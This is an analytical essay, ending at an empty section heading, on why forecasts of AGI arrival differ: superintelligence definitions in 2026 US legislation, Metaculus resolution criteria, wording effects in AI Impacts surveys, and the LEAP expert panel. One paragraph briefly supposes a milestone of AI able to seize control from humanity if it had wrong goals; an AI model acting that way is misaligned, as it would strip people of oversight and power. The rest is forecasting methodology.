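A bill before Congress in autumn 2026 combined a compute threshold with a definition of superintelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would pause development of systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations until a new federal department had set safety rules. The department's head would adjust the threshold every year, so forecasters estimating when AI would cross it would also have to predict the adjustments.

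The same bill would ban artificial superintelligence. An AI system would count as superintelligent if it outdid people at most kinds of thinking, *or* if it could act in ways that would destroy humanity or strip it of power. The second condition is a strategic milestone. A system that could do nothing except design and spread a deadly virus might meet it, although hardly any researchers would call that system superintelligent.

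On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term means the same as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The term therefore includes existing systems such as a program that recommends films, whereas Toner had recommended "superintelligence" because it seemed safely beyond existing systems.

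The order also gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. The order doesn't require the proposal to be public.

On the day he signed the order, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* describes its commitments, under which companies that develop and deploy frontier models promise internal controls, outside audits and board oversight for risks that include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. These commitments apply whether or not any model is superintelligent in the older sense. A few days earlier, Washington had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which Beijing called an AI dialogue in its own statement. The name is therefore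 not evidence that either government thought superintelligence had arrived or was imminent.

Some lawmakers do write rules around a milestone that laboratories would recognise. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's plans to revise a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to develop their successors with almost no human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. This comes close to the AI Futures Project's milestones for automated research, but a duty to disclose such work does not show when Trahan expects it.

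### What preparation reveals about dates

Officials rarely say when they expect AGI, so claims that they disagree with the laboratories about timelines are mostly inferred from what they prepare for. Those preparations are weak evidence of when they expect AGI to arrive.

Suppose a government can spend $C$ to prevent a loss of $L$, which it will otherwise suffer if a certain AI capability arrives by 2030. If $p$ is the probability that the capability arrives by then, the spending is worthwhile on average when

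$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If preparation costs $2 billion and prevents a loss of $100 billion, it is worthwhile as long as the capability has more than a 2% chance of arriving by 2030. An official who supports the spending may put that chance at 3% or at 60%. We can infer that she thinks it is above 2%, but her median arrival date could be 2028 or 2070.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments make comprehensive plans for AGI even if they think it unlikely, as they should for a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI and national security in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. The exercise shows that officials took the possibility of AGI seriously, which is compatible with almost any forecast.

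A lack of preparation is also hard to interpret. *The NDAA*, a July 2026 analysis of the defence act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set up its steering committee, which has no dedicated staff or budget. Congress may have thought AGI was distant, or it may have left the Pentagon to find the money. Urgent language can wrongly suggest that policymakers expect AGI soon. The analysis quotes the line "speed wins" from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January memo on AI strategy, but a country might want to adopt today's AI quickly even if it never expected AGI.

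The European assessment that AGI "could plausibly emerge" in 2030–2040 or earlier is a partial exception because it names a period. But it gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 20% could accept it as readily as someone who puts it at 80%.

When people in policy discussions do refer to dates, they often take them from forecasters. Several participants at the event summarised by the Federation of American Scientists noted that expert timelines had shortened, and treated this as a reason to plan early. Treating the participants' view as separate evidence of when AGI will arrive would mean counting the experts' forecasts twice.

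## Fixed resolution criteria: what forecasting platforms ask

Forecasting platforms try to make sure that everyone answering a question is predicting the same event. They attach resolution criteria to each question, which are written conditions for deciding whether the event has happened. Most of the platform dates that people quote for AGI come from two Metaculus questions, the weaker *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and the stronger *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Headline writers rarely say which one they mean. For example, Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) took its date from the weaker question.

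### The weak question

Metaculus itself contributed to the confusion, because the weak question originally asked about AGI. Under its first title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, it required a single system that could do four things:

1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. (In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", what is too big?)
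3. Match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages.
4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified", so four specialised programs joined together wouldn't count. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or describe its progress in the game. Either a public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers would resolve the question. If people disputed the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing would vote on it.

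The Loebner medal can no longer be won, as the contest was last held in 2019. The International Herald Tribune (2001) described the medal as a $25,000 prize for a program that fooled half the judges in a text conversation, which no program ever did. Johnson, of the University of California, San Diego, reports that judges in a March 2025 Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. That is well above the Loebner threshold, but the conversations lasted only five minutes. Metaculus's administrators have said they expect an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, and a LessWrong post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), considered the Loebner condition the hardest of the four for that reason.

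In February 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game unmet. The credit to GPT-3 looks slightly generous, since OpenAI's published scores for it were just under 90% on the original challenge and lower on a harder version. The SAT condition used to allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Metaculus has since dropped that limit, which a developer that trains on much of the internet could hardly have shown it met.

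So Montezuma's Revenge is probably the last condition left to meet, unless Metaculus insists on a tougher Turing test. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 by playing them, which suggests that a current model might manage it. But those games wait for the player's next move, while Montezuma's Revenge needs well-timed jumps. A model that has read walkthroughs online might also break the rule about learning from the screen alone.

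The Metaculus question *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* requires AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes. Laboratories have little commercial reason to find out whether it can. In December 2024 the median forecast was July 2025, and in November 2025 it was April 2026. Both times, forecasters expected success in roughly half a year.

### The strong question

The strong question asks only that "at least some humans" could meet its conditions, whereas the weak one had in mind a typical college graduate. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces Metaculus's wording. A single unified system must be able to:

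1. Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to unmask the machine.
2. Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions.
3. Average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects that Hendrycks and others published in 2020.
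4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with its first answer.

Leading models have scored above 90% on MMLU since 2024, according to their developers. They would very probably pass the programming condition too, but developers have mostly moved on to harder coding tests and seldom report an APPS score. Someone would have to organise the two-hour Turing test, and Metaculus's administrators would have to approve its design. No robot is publicly known to have built the car, although one demonstration would satisfy that condition.

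Assembling the model car is the requirement most likely to be met last. In October 2025, forecasters on a separate Metaculus question expected an AI to first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test in May 2029, four years before the strong question's median at the time. If that test is about as hard as the one in the strong question, the later median mostly reflected the other requirements.

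Part of the four years may simply come from requiring everything at once. Suppose each of four conditions has an 85% chance of being met by 2030, and the chances are independent. The chance that all four are met is

$$0.85^4 \approx 0.52,$$

so a forecaster can be confident about every condition and still barely expect the question to resolve. The conditions aren't really independent, because the same advances help with several of them, and this makes the effect smaller.

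Manifold, where people bet play money, copies these criteria in its market *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The market has shown an expected year of 2036, later than any recent Metaculus median. But an expected year is a mean, and a long right tail makes the mean later than the median, so the two groups may disagree less than they appear to.

### Where the criteria and the idea come apart

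A system could satisfy every condition on both lists and still be unable to hold a job, because neither list requires it to remember last week's work or finish a month-long project. The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worries that a rigid model could resolve the question without being able to develop new capabilities for itself. Traders gave that outcome a 76% chance, but very few took part, and the market's resolution depends on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

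The criteria can also exclude a system that many people would call general. Johnson describes four scholars in San Diego who argue that current language models already constitute AGI by reasonable standards, but neither Metaculus question had resolved by late October 2026. The strong question requires a robot to assemble a toy Ferrari, so it would stay open even if a model could do the work of every lawyer, programmer and mathematician.

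The platform's forecasts point to this problem. In October, Metaculus had a median of September 2027 for weakly general AI and 28 months between that and the first superintelligent AI. Together, these give January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. Medians don't add exactly, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. Still, it would be odd to expect a superintelligence before a general AI unless the criteria for "general" depended on something incidental.

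A question may also fail because the test it relies on disappears. In September 2021 a user opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) on Metaculus. The median forecast was July 2031, but Metaculus closed the question after about a month, and its official result is "Ambiguous". The weak question avoids this problem by accepting any test of the same type, but someone then has to judge which tests count.

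Metaculus awards points for accuracy, so forecasters have a reason to predict all of this. Someone who believes that general AI already exists, but that nobody will bother with the Atari game before 2029, should enter 2029. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus "constantly" trip up their users by gaming resolution criteria. Other forecasters may never have read the criteria and may be predicting when AGI as they imagine it will arrive. The fixed criteria then hide the kind of misunderstanding that Chalmers counts as a verbal dispute.

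### Why the weak question's date moved

For about a year the weak question's median moved steadily later, while AI systems improved quickly.

| Date of the forecast | Weak question, median | Strong question, median |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
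| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Measured progress gave forecasters little reason to doubt AI, even though the first year of this could be read as growing doubt. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his own and others' predictions for the previous 18 months. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% a year early and 94% by September. Most forecasters had expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person three hours four times out of five. It reached that level in April.

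A duller explanation accounts for most of the movement. When a forecaster gives an event a good chance of happening this year and the year passes without it, the remaining probability lies in later years, and the median moves later even if nothing else has changed. In August 2025 the weak question's forecasters put a 25% chance on dates before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. If we spread the probability evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before late July 2026. Once that time had passed without a result, the new median would be the point that had originally marked

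$$0.36 + \frac{1 - 0.36}{2} = 0.68$$

of the distribution, which lies in 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028. It had moved *less* than waiting alone would have moved it, so the forecasters had probably become more optimistic in the meantime.

Forecasters on the strong question had put only a 25% chance on it resolving before late November 2027, so a year without a result gave them less reason to revise their forecasts, and the median hardly changed.

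This calculation treats the lack of a resolution as evidence that no suitable system existed. If the question stayed open because nobody had tried the game, the delay was due to the test rather than to AI's limitations. At least one forecaster reasoned along these lines, betting against the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* specifically because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. That market had looser criteria than Metaculus and relied on agreement among industry experts, a standard another trader rejected, arguing that the experts are biased.

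Metaculus also lets people vote on the "key factors" behind a forecast, but these reveal very little. In October 2025, the two most popular factors under the weak question were a Chinese war over Taiwan and AI being admitted to an art school in Vienna. Under the strong question, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records votes that a collapse in funding and strict American regulation would bring general AI *earlier*. Either the labels are the wrong way round or the voters weren't serious. None of the leading factors mentions the Atari game or the model car.

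Between July and October 2026, the median for the weak question moved almost a year earlier, and the median for the strong question moved almost two years earlier. The most likely cause is news about AI, which in those months included Astra's release and solutions to a series of mathematics problems. Time passing without a resolution can't explain the shifts, because it only pushes the dates later. A change in how people expected the Atari condition to resolve can't explain both, because the strong question doesn't include that condition.

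The October forecast for the weak question also had a quarter of its probability before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of this may come from people who had not updated old forecasts. But under the original rules, the question resolves to the day someone first publicly described the winning system, even if the judges recognise it only later. A forecaster who thinks Astra, announced on 3 September, could already pass would therefore be right to choose a past date. Their remaining uncertainty is largely about whether anyone will run the tests and what the judges will accept.

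### A clear milestone or an important one

An ideal milestone would track something people care about, be concrete and easy to forecast, and depend only on the AI system. Each of the familiar milestones lacks at least one of these qualities. HLMI is fairly clear, but machines will probably have upended society well before they do *every* task better and more cheaply than people. "Transformative AI" matters by definition, but it is hard to say which system qualifies. Suppose that, without further progress, one year's AI would transform the economy within ten years, and the next year's AI would do it in one. The second system brings about the transformation, although the first would have been enough.

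Making such an idea precise can leave us understanding it less well. The Effective Altruism Forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* compares this to defining happiness as the number of times a person smiles in a day. The post's own choice of measure now looks poor, however. It cited scores below 5% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 as a sign that AI was making little progress on tasks that were hard for it. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the best score before 2027 to be 96.5%.

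People who use forecasts for planning have a reason to accept vague questions. They want to know how long they have to prepare, so they might ask when AI could seize control from humanity if it had the wrong goals, when it will have made half of all people permanently unemployable, or when it will have doubled the pace of technological progress. These events could happen many years apart. Using one of them to avoid arguments about AGI might also produce the same arguments, because each could remain in dispute long after it happened. Nobody can observe that an AI system *could* take over if it never tries, and it takes years to tell whether people are permanently unemployable.

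The argument for keeping such milestones is that a clearer one only moves the difficulty elsewhere. We could ask when AI will be able to replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, but a planner would then also need to forecast how long before or after that date the danger arrives. The date would also depend heavily on the last few jobs. If slightly more than 1% of remote jobs stay with people because the law requires a responsible human, or because clients want to deal with one, the milestone might never arrive, even though this would have no bearing on the danger.

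Whether the vague milestone or the clear one is more useful to a planner depends on which is larger, the ambiguity of the vague one or the uncertainty about the lag between the two. Suppose people would argue for three years over whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, and the doubling could come anywhere from five years before the 99% mark to five years after it. A planner who switched to the clear milestone would avoid three years of ambiguity but take on ten years of uncertainty about the lag. For comparing or scoring forecasters, the vague milestone is much worse, because each forecaster may have a different event in mind and no one can say afterwards who was right.

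Metaculus's strong question gives up a lot of relevance for clarity, more than it had to. Few people who ask when AGI will arrive care about the model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work, so its AGI date would differ from the strong question's even if the same people forecast both. If Metaculus published a date for each of the four conditions, as it already does for something close to the first, readers could ignore the car and see how much earlier forecasters expect the other three.

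## How far the date moves when only the question changes

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Each time, it asked different members of the same population differently worded questions about the same future. The surveys therefore show how far the predicted date can move when only the wording changes, which in 2023 was 69 years.

### One population, two questions

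*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2022 they received responses from 738 researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In October 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and 2,778 people responded. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, that was 15% of the roughly 20,000 people it contacted. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part.

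The survey then assigned its questions at random. In 2023, 1,714 people gave forecasts for HLMI and another 774 for FAOL. Those who did not reply may have held different views. For example, researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond and tended to expect HLMI earlier, so a complete response might have brought the dates forward a little. But non-response should hardly affect the gap between the two questions, because the random assignment came after people had agreed to take part, and about 95% of those who started finished.

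The HLMI question asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The FAOL question asks about occupations instead, and counts labour as fully automated once "machines could be built" to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions tell respondents to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

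Each respondent gives three points on a curve, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. Grace and her colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's points, average the probabilities for each year, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. Averaging the years themselves would be useless, since the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

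| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 round until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, about 10%. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues the survey draws on.

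The size of the gap depends heavily on which probability we choose. In 2023 the respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, only ten years later. Adamczewski reran the original method in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) and found a gap of 20 years at a probability of 20%. At 80% the dates were 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL. The 2843 date is a poor guide to anyone's view of the 29th century, since it comes from curves extrapolated far beyond most people's answers, but it shows that the 69-year gap describes only the middle of the distributions.

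### Asking for a year or for a probability

The surveys also vary the format of the question. Half of the respondents name the year by which a milestone will have a given chance of being feasible (the "fixed-probabilities" format). The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within a given number of years (the "fixed-years" format). If a person's beliefs form a single curve of probability over time, their answers in either format are points on that curve.

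In 2023, people asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by about 2040. Those asked for probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away, in about 2057. Sarma and colleagues describe the effect of framing as ten to 15 years, but the difference between the survey paper's figures is 17 years. Adamczewski's tables of the unprocessed answers show the same pattern without fitted curves.

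| What the survey asked for (2023) | Median answer, HLMI | Median answer, FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

In the HLMI column, the median respondent asked for a year put the 50% chance 20 years away, while the median respondent asked for a probability gave only 30% at 20 years and didn't give 50% until 40. The same thing happens with milestones that are much less open to interpretation. When asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median respondent said 50%, but about 85% of those asked for the year with a 50% chance named 2043 or earlier.

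Differences in definition explain none of this effect, because both halves of the respondents read the same definition. Respondents may be treating the years printed in the question as a reasonable range, so that someone who might have written "15 years" sees 10, 20 and 40 and spreads their probability across them. Changing how the question is asked can double the time people expect to wait, even when the event is the same.

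The format effect doesn't produce the 69-year gap, because the researchers chose the format independently of the milestone. But it shows that two randomly chosen groups can give different dates even when they have the same event in mind. Changing the question from tasks to occupations had a larger effect, multiplying the expected wait by almost four, from 24 years to 93.

### How much delay the definitions could justify

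The survey medians put FAOL later than HLMI, which is inconsistent with the definitions read literally. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can do every task that makes up a surgeon's or a plumber's job, so those jobs are fully automatable too. HLMI therefore implies FAOL, and a consistent forecaster can't give FAOL the later date. If anything, FAOL should come first, since its definition requires only that suitable machines *could be built*.

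Grace and colleagues are slightly more cautious. They write that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close, and that they don't know what accounts for the gap. The phrase "every task" in the definition of HLMI presumably includes deciding what to do next, since human workers do that too. This weakens the argument that FAOL could come later because an occupation is more than a list of tasks. On that argument, a machine could beat doctors at each task separately and still make a poor doctor, because a hospital doctor also has to decide which task comes next, remember last week's patients and take responsibility when things go wrong.

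Even a generous allowance for the difference between HLMI and FAOL leaves most of the gap between their dates unexplained. The survey also asked what would follow HLMI, and the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be *vastly* better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. That is well beyond the ability FAOL requires, though the question didn't mention cost. If FAOL lagged HLMI by 30 years, its median would fall somewhere in the 2070s or 2080s rather than in 2116.

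The two questions also differ in their instructions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. A researcher who fears a world war might reasonably give FAOL a later date for that reason. But this fear would have to be very strong and very common. In Adamczewski's recalculation, FAOL has a 20% chance by 2051, while HLMI has slightly more than 50%. Suppose the milestones are the same event and $d$ is the chance of a disruption that prevents it from happening by 2051. To explain the difference we need roughly

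$$(1-d) \times 0.5 = 0.2,$$

so $d = 0.6$. The researchers would have to think it more likely than not that science will suffer a disaster within 28 years. It would be surprising if they did, and the missing instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

### Why researchers date occupations so late

The changes between surveys count against the simplest explanation, which is that respondents see a true lag and expect machines to master tasks first and whole jobs much later. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, while the date for FAOL moved 48 years closer. If FAOL were HLMI plus a roughly fixed delay, both dates would have moved by about the same amount. A lag could explain the difference only if researchers had concluded within 16 months that the step from tasks to jobs would take 35 years less than they had thought.

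The waiting times follow a more regular pattern than the gaps. In both groups the wait shrank by a little over a third between 2022 and 2023. By December 2024 it was 18 years for HLMI and 74 for FAOL, still a ratio of about four to one. Respondents seem to place FAOL several times further away than HLMI, no matter how far away they place HLMI. So the narrowing of the gap to 56 years doesn't show that researchers have begun to treat the questions as equivalent.

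A more plausible explanation is that people picture different things when they read "occupations" and "tasks". In machine learning, a task is often something like translation or image recognition, with a dataset and a score. An AI researcher who reads "every task" may think of a long list of such problems, many of which machines have already solved. "Occupation" brings to mind a person in a workplace, with customers, colleagues and a body. Some respondents may also think about when employers will replace people, despite instructions not to.

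The order of the questions also supports this interpretation. Before dating FAOL, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an existing job that would be among the last to become automatable, and date that. They then gave a date for *all* occupations, which logically can't come before the date they had just given for one of the hardest. Both milestones depend on the last item on a very long list, much as Metaculus's strong question may depend on its model car requirement, but only the FAOL group had to think about what that item might be.

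If this is the main cause, FAOL is not necessarily the distorted answer. The lead-in may have made respondents focus on one job that is hard to automate and exaggerate the delay, or it may have made them take the word "all" seriously for the first time. A third set of answers in the 2023 survey is closer to HLMI. Respondents estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that progress forward gave a median of 19 more years, against 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This is only weak support for HLMI, because few areas of AI research have much to do with wiring a house or caring for a patient.

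The distribution of answers also fits the idea that respondents pictured different things. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100 the FAOL respondents split into two large clusters, one nearly certain that every occupation would be automatable and the other nearly certain that some would not. The HLMI answers were widely spread but showed no strong split of this kind. Since both groups were random samples of the same researchers, a deep division over the future of the technology should have appeared in both. More likely, the FAOL respondents split because they interpreted the question differently, perhaps depending on whether they could think of a job that machines would never do.

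Alternatively, many researchers may have no settled belief about such distant milestones and make up an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. The difference between the two formats supports this, because the event is the same in both. Answers to concrete questions also changed less between surveys. For the 32 specific tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a good school essay, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, although most of these dates were about a decade away or less and so had less room to move. Adamczewski notes that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that the experts disagree. Grace, who has led all four surveys, lists inconsistency between framings first among their limitations.

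Nobody dated both milestones, so no individual has contradicted themselves, but the last two explanations are also hard to separate. AI Impacts could separate them by asking some people both questions and pointing out that HLMI seems to imply FAOL. Respondents who had pictured different events would keep their two dates and explain how the events differ. People with no settled view would probably move one date towards the other. A simpler test would be to remove the lead-in about surgeons and truck drivers, or to have the HLMI group start by naming the hardest task they can think of and estimating when it will be automated.

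### What the gap can and cannot measure

The 69 years are the full effect of moving a researcher from one question to the other, including the effects of the definition, the preceding questions and the missing assumption about science. The definitional difference can account for only part of this gap, and on a literal reading it accounts for none. If respondents pictured different events, some of the gap is definitional in the broad sense that covers misreadings, but nobody knows how much. If the other influences also push FAOL later, as seems likely, 69 years is an upper limit on the definitional difference between these two questions for these respondents. The surveys provide no lower limit above zero.

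Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one and pools the answers with equal weight, which gives a median of 2073. He argues that readers will remember a single number anyway, and that the original analysis already combines the two answer formats, which also differ a great deal. That seems right if the gap comes only from the wording. But if the groups had different events in mind, 2073 is not an estimate for either event, and pooling has the same fault as averaging the two answers for Ann and Ben. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement.

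Most people hear only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results and found that six quoted only the HLMI median, one quoted both the HLMI and FAOL medians, and 13 quoted neither. If the articles had quoted FAOL instead, readers would have thought that AI researchers expected human-level machines in the 22nd century.

Changing the question can move the date further than changing the community. Leaving out full automation of labor (FAOL), the main headline dates run from 2027 for the AI Futures Project to 2050 for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a range of 23 years. Changing the question within one community moved the date three times as far in 2023 and more than twice as far in December 2024. Even asking for a year rather than a probability moved it by 17 years.

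Some differences between groups that use the same term are smaller still. Half of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, many of them apparently junior AI professionals, expected HLMI by 2030. That is 12 years before the median in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. If both groups meant the same thing by HLMI, definitions explain none of this gap, but a difference in how the question was asked could.

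It would be wrong to attribute 69 years, or even 17, of every dispute about timelines to definitions. AI Impacts' respondents spend about a quarter of an hour on the whole survey, and many have given the subject little thought. Forecasters who have worked on one milestone for months, and who look at their whole distribution before publishing it, may be much less sensitive to wording. Laboratories and economists also forecast substantively different milestones, a working system and a transformed economy, so the part of their gap that comes from definitions could be smaller or larger than any in these surveys. But if a newspaper had put the HLMI question to a random half of a machine-learning conference and the FAOL question to the other half, and labelled the halves "technologists" and "economists", it could have reported a conflict of nearly 70 years between two groups whose beliefs were,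 on average, the same.

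## Disagreement that remains about the same capability

The AI Impacts surveys asked one community different questions. To measure how much people disagree about AI itself, we need to compare different people's forecasts of the same event, based on the same description.

### The expert panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, AI industry professionals and policy researchers, and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe this panel, known as LEAP, which has 339 experts. It produced the 2050 date for AGI in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

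1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025.
2. Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panelists will *agree* before 2100 that such a system exists, and in which year that would happen. It did not ask directly when the system will exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

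The date therefore includes the time experts need to recognise AGI. Someone who expects the system in 2044 but thinks the panel will argue about it until 2049 should answer 2049. A system that a laboratory keeps for its own use doesn't count. The institute also words the definition differently in a footnote, which refers to *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work and doesn't mention cost.

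Questions about what a panel will think are easy to misread. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines a LEAP question asking what percentage of panelists would judge in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The institute had reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects the panel to be unanimous either way, should think the most likely result is that 0% of panelists will say progress was rapid. The post argues that many respondents probably misread the question. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings held.

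The typical expert gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it arrives before 2100. This 26-year range reflects one expert's uncertainty, not the distance between optimistic and pessimistic experts. The typical expert's unconditional median falls where this distribution reaches 62.5%, about halfway between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065. That gives roughly 2057, although medians from many people don't combine exactly.

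Murphy and colleagues compare the two kinds of spread across LEAP's earlier questions. The total variance of a set of forecasts has two parts:

$$\text{total} = \text{average uncertainty within a forecast} + \text{disagreement between forecasters}.$$

Differences between the experts' central estimates and the experts' own uncertainty each account for roughly half of the variance. If all the experts adopted the same central estimate but stayed as uncertain as before, the variance would halve, but the standard deviation would fall by only about 30%.

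The AGI results aren't broken down by profession. For the panel's first three surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Superforecasters' predictions were also close to the experts', and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. By spring 2026, the superforecasters predicted an earlier date for AGI than the experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

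All three groups made almost the same forecast for the end of 2026, then eight months away: AI would manage tasks of between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. The groups still differed by up to nine years on when AI would manage a full working day.

### One mathematics question with two readings

Experts' forecasts varied much more on LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize problems. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). The median for 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and a quarter said 30% or less. The top tenth said at least 95%, and the bottom tenth at most 10%. Experts from different professions gave similar answers,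 as did superforecasters and the public.

The experts' written reasons show that some of this spread comes from different definitions. Experts with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful speedup of joint work by humans and AI as substantial assistance, while those with low forecasts tended to require a contribution that mathematicians probably could not have produced without AI. The institute did not collect separate probabilities for the two readings, so we can't tell how much of the 51-point gap between 30% and 81% comes from this difference.

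Some forecasters who gave low probabilities also cited the prize rules, which require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award. The only award so far took more than seven years. This delay could explain low probabilities for 2027 and 2030, but it matters much less for 2040.

Optimists and sceptics also had a factual disagreement about what kind of mathematics AI can do. Optimists pointed to gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to rapid progress on FrontierMath. A mathematician on the panel replied that gifted students can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Other sceptics thought Millennium problems require new concepts that language models can't invent, or noted that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years.

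If Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis stands, it will be strong evidence against the sceptics on the broad reading. The question would remain open on the strict reading until mathematicians judged whether he could have found the proof without Claude. Even then, the two-year rule would delay any prize until at least November 2028.

### Remote jobs and economic growth

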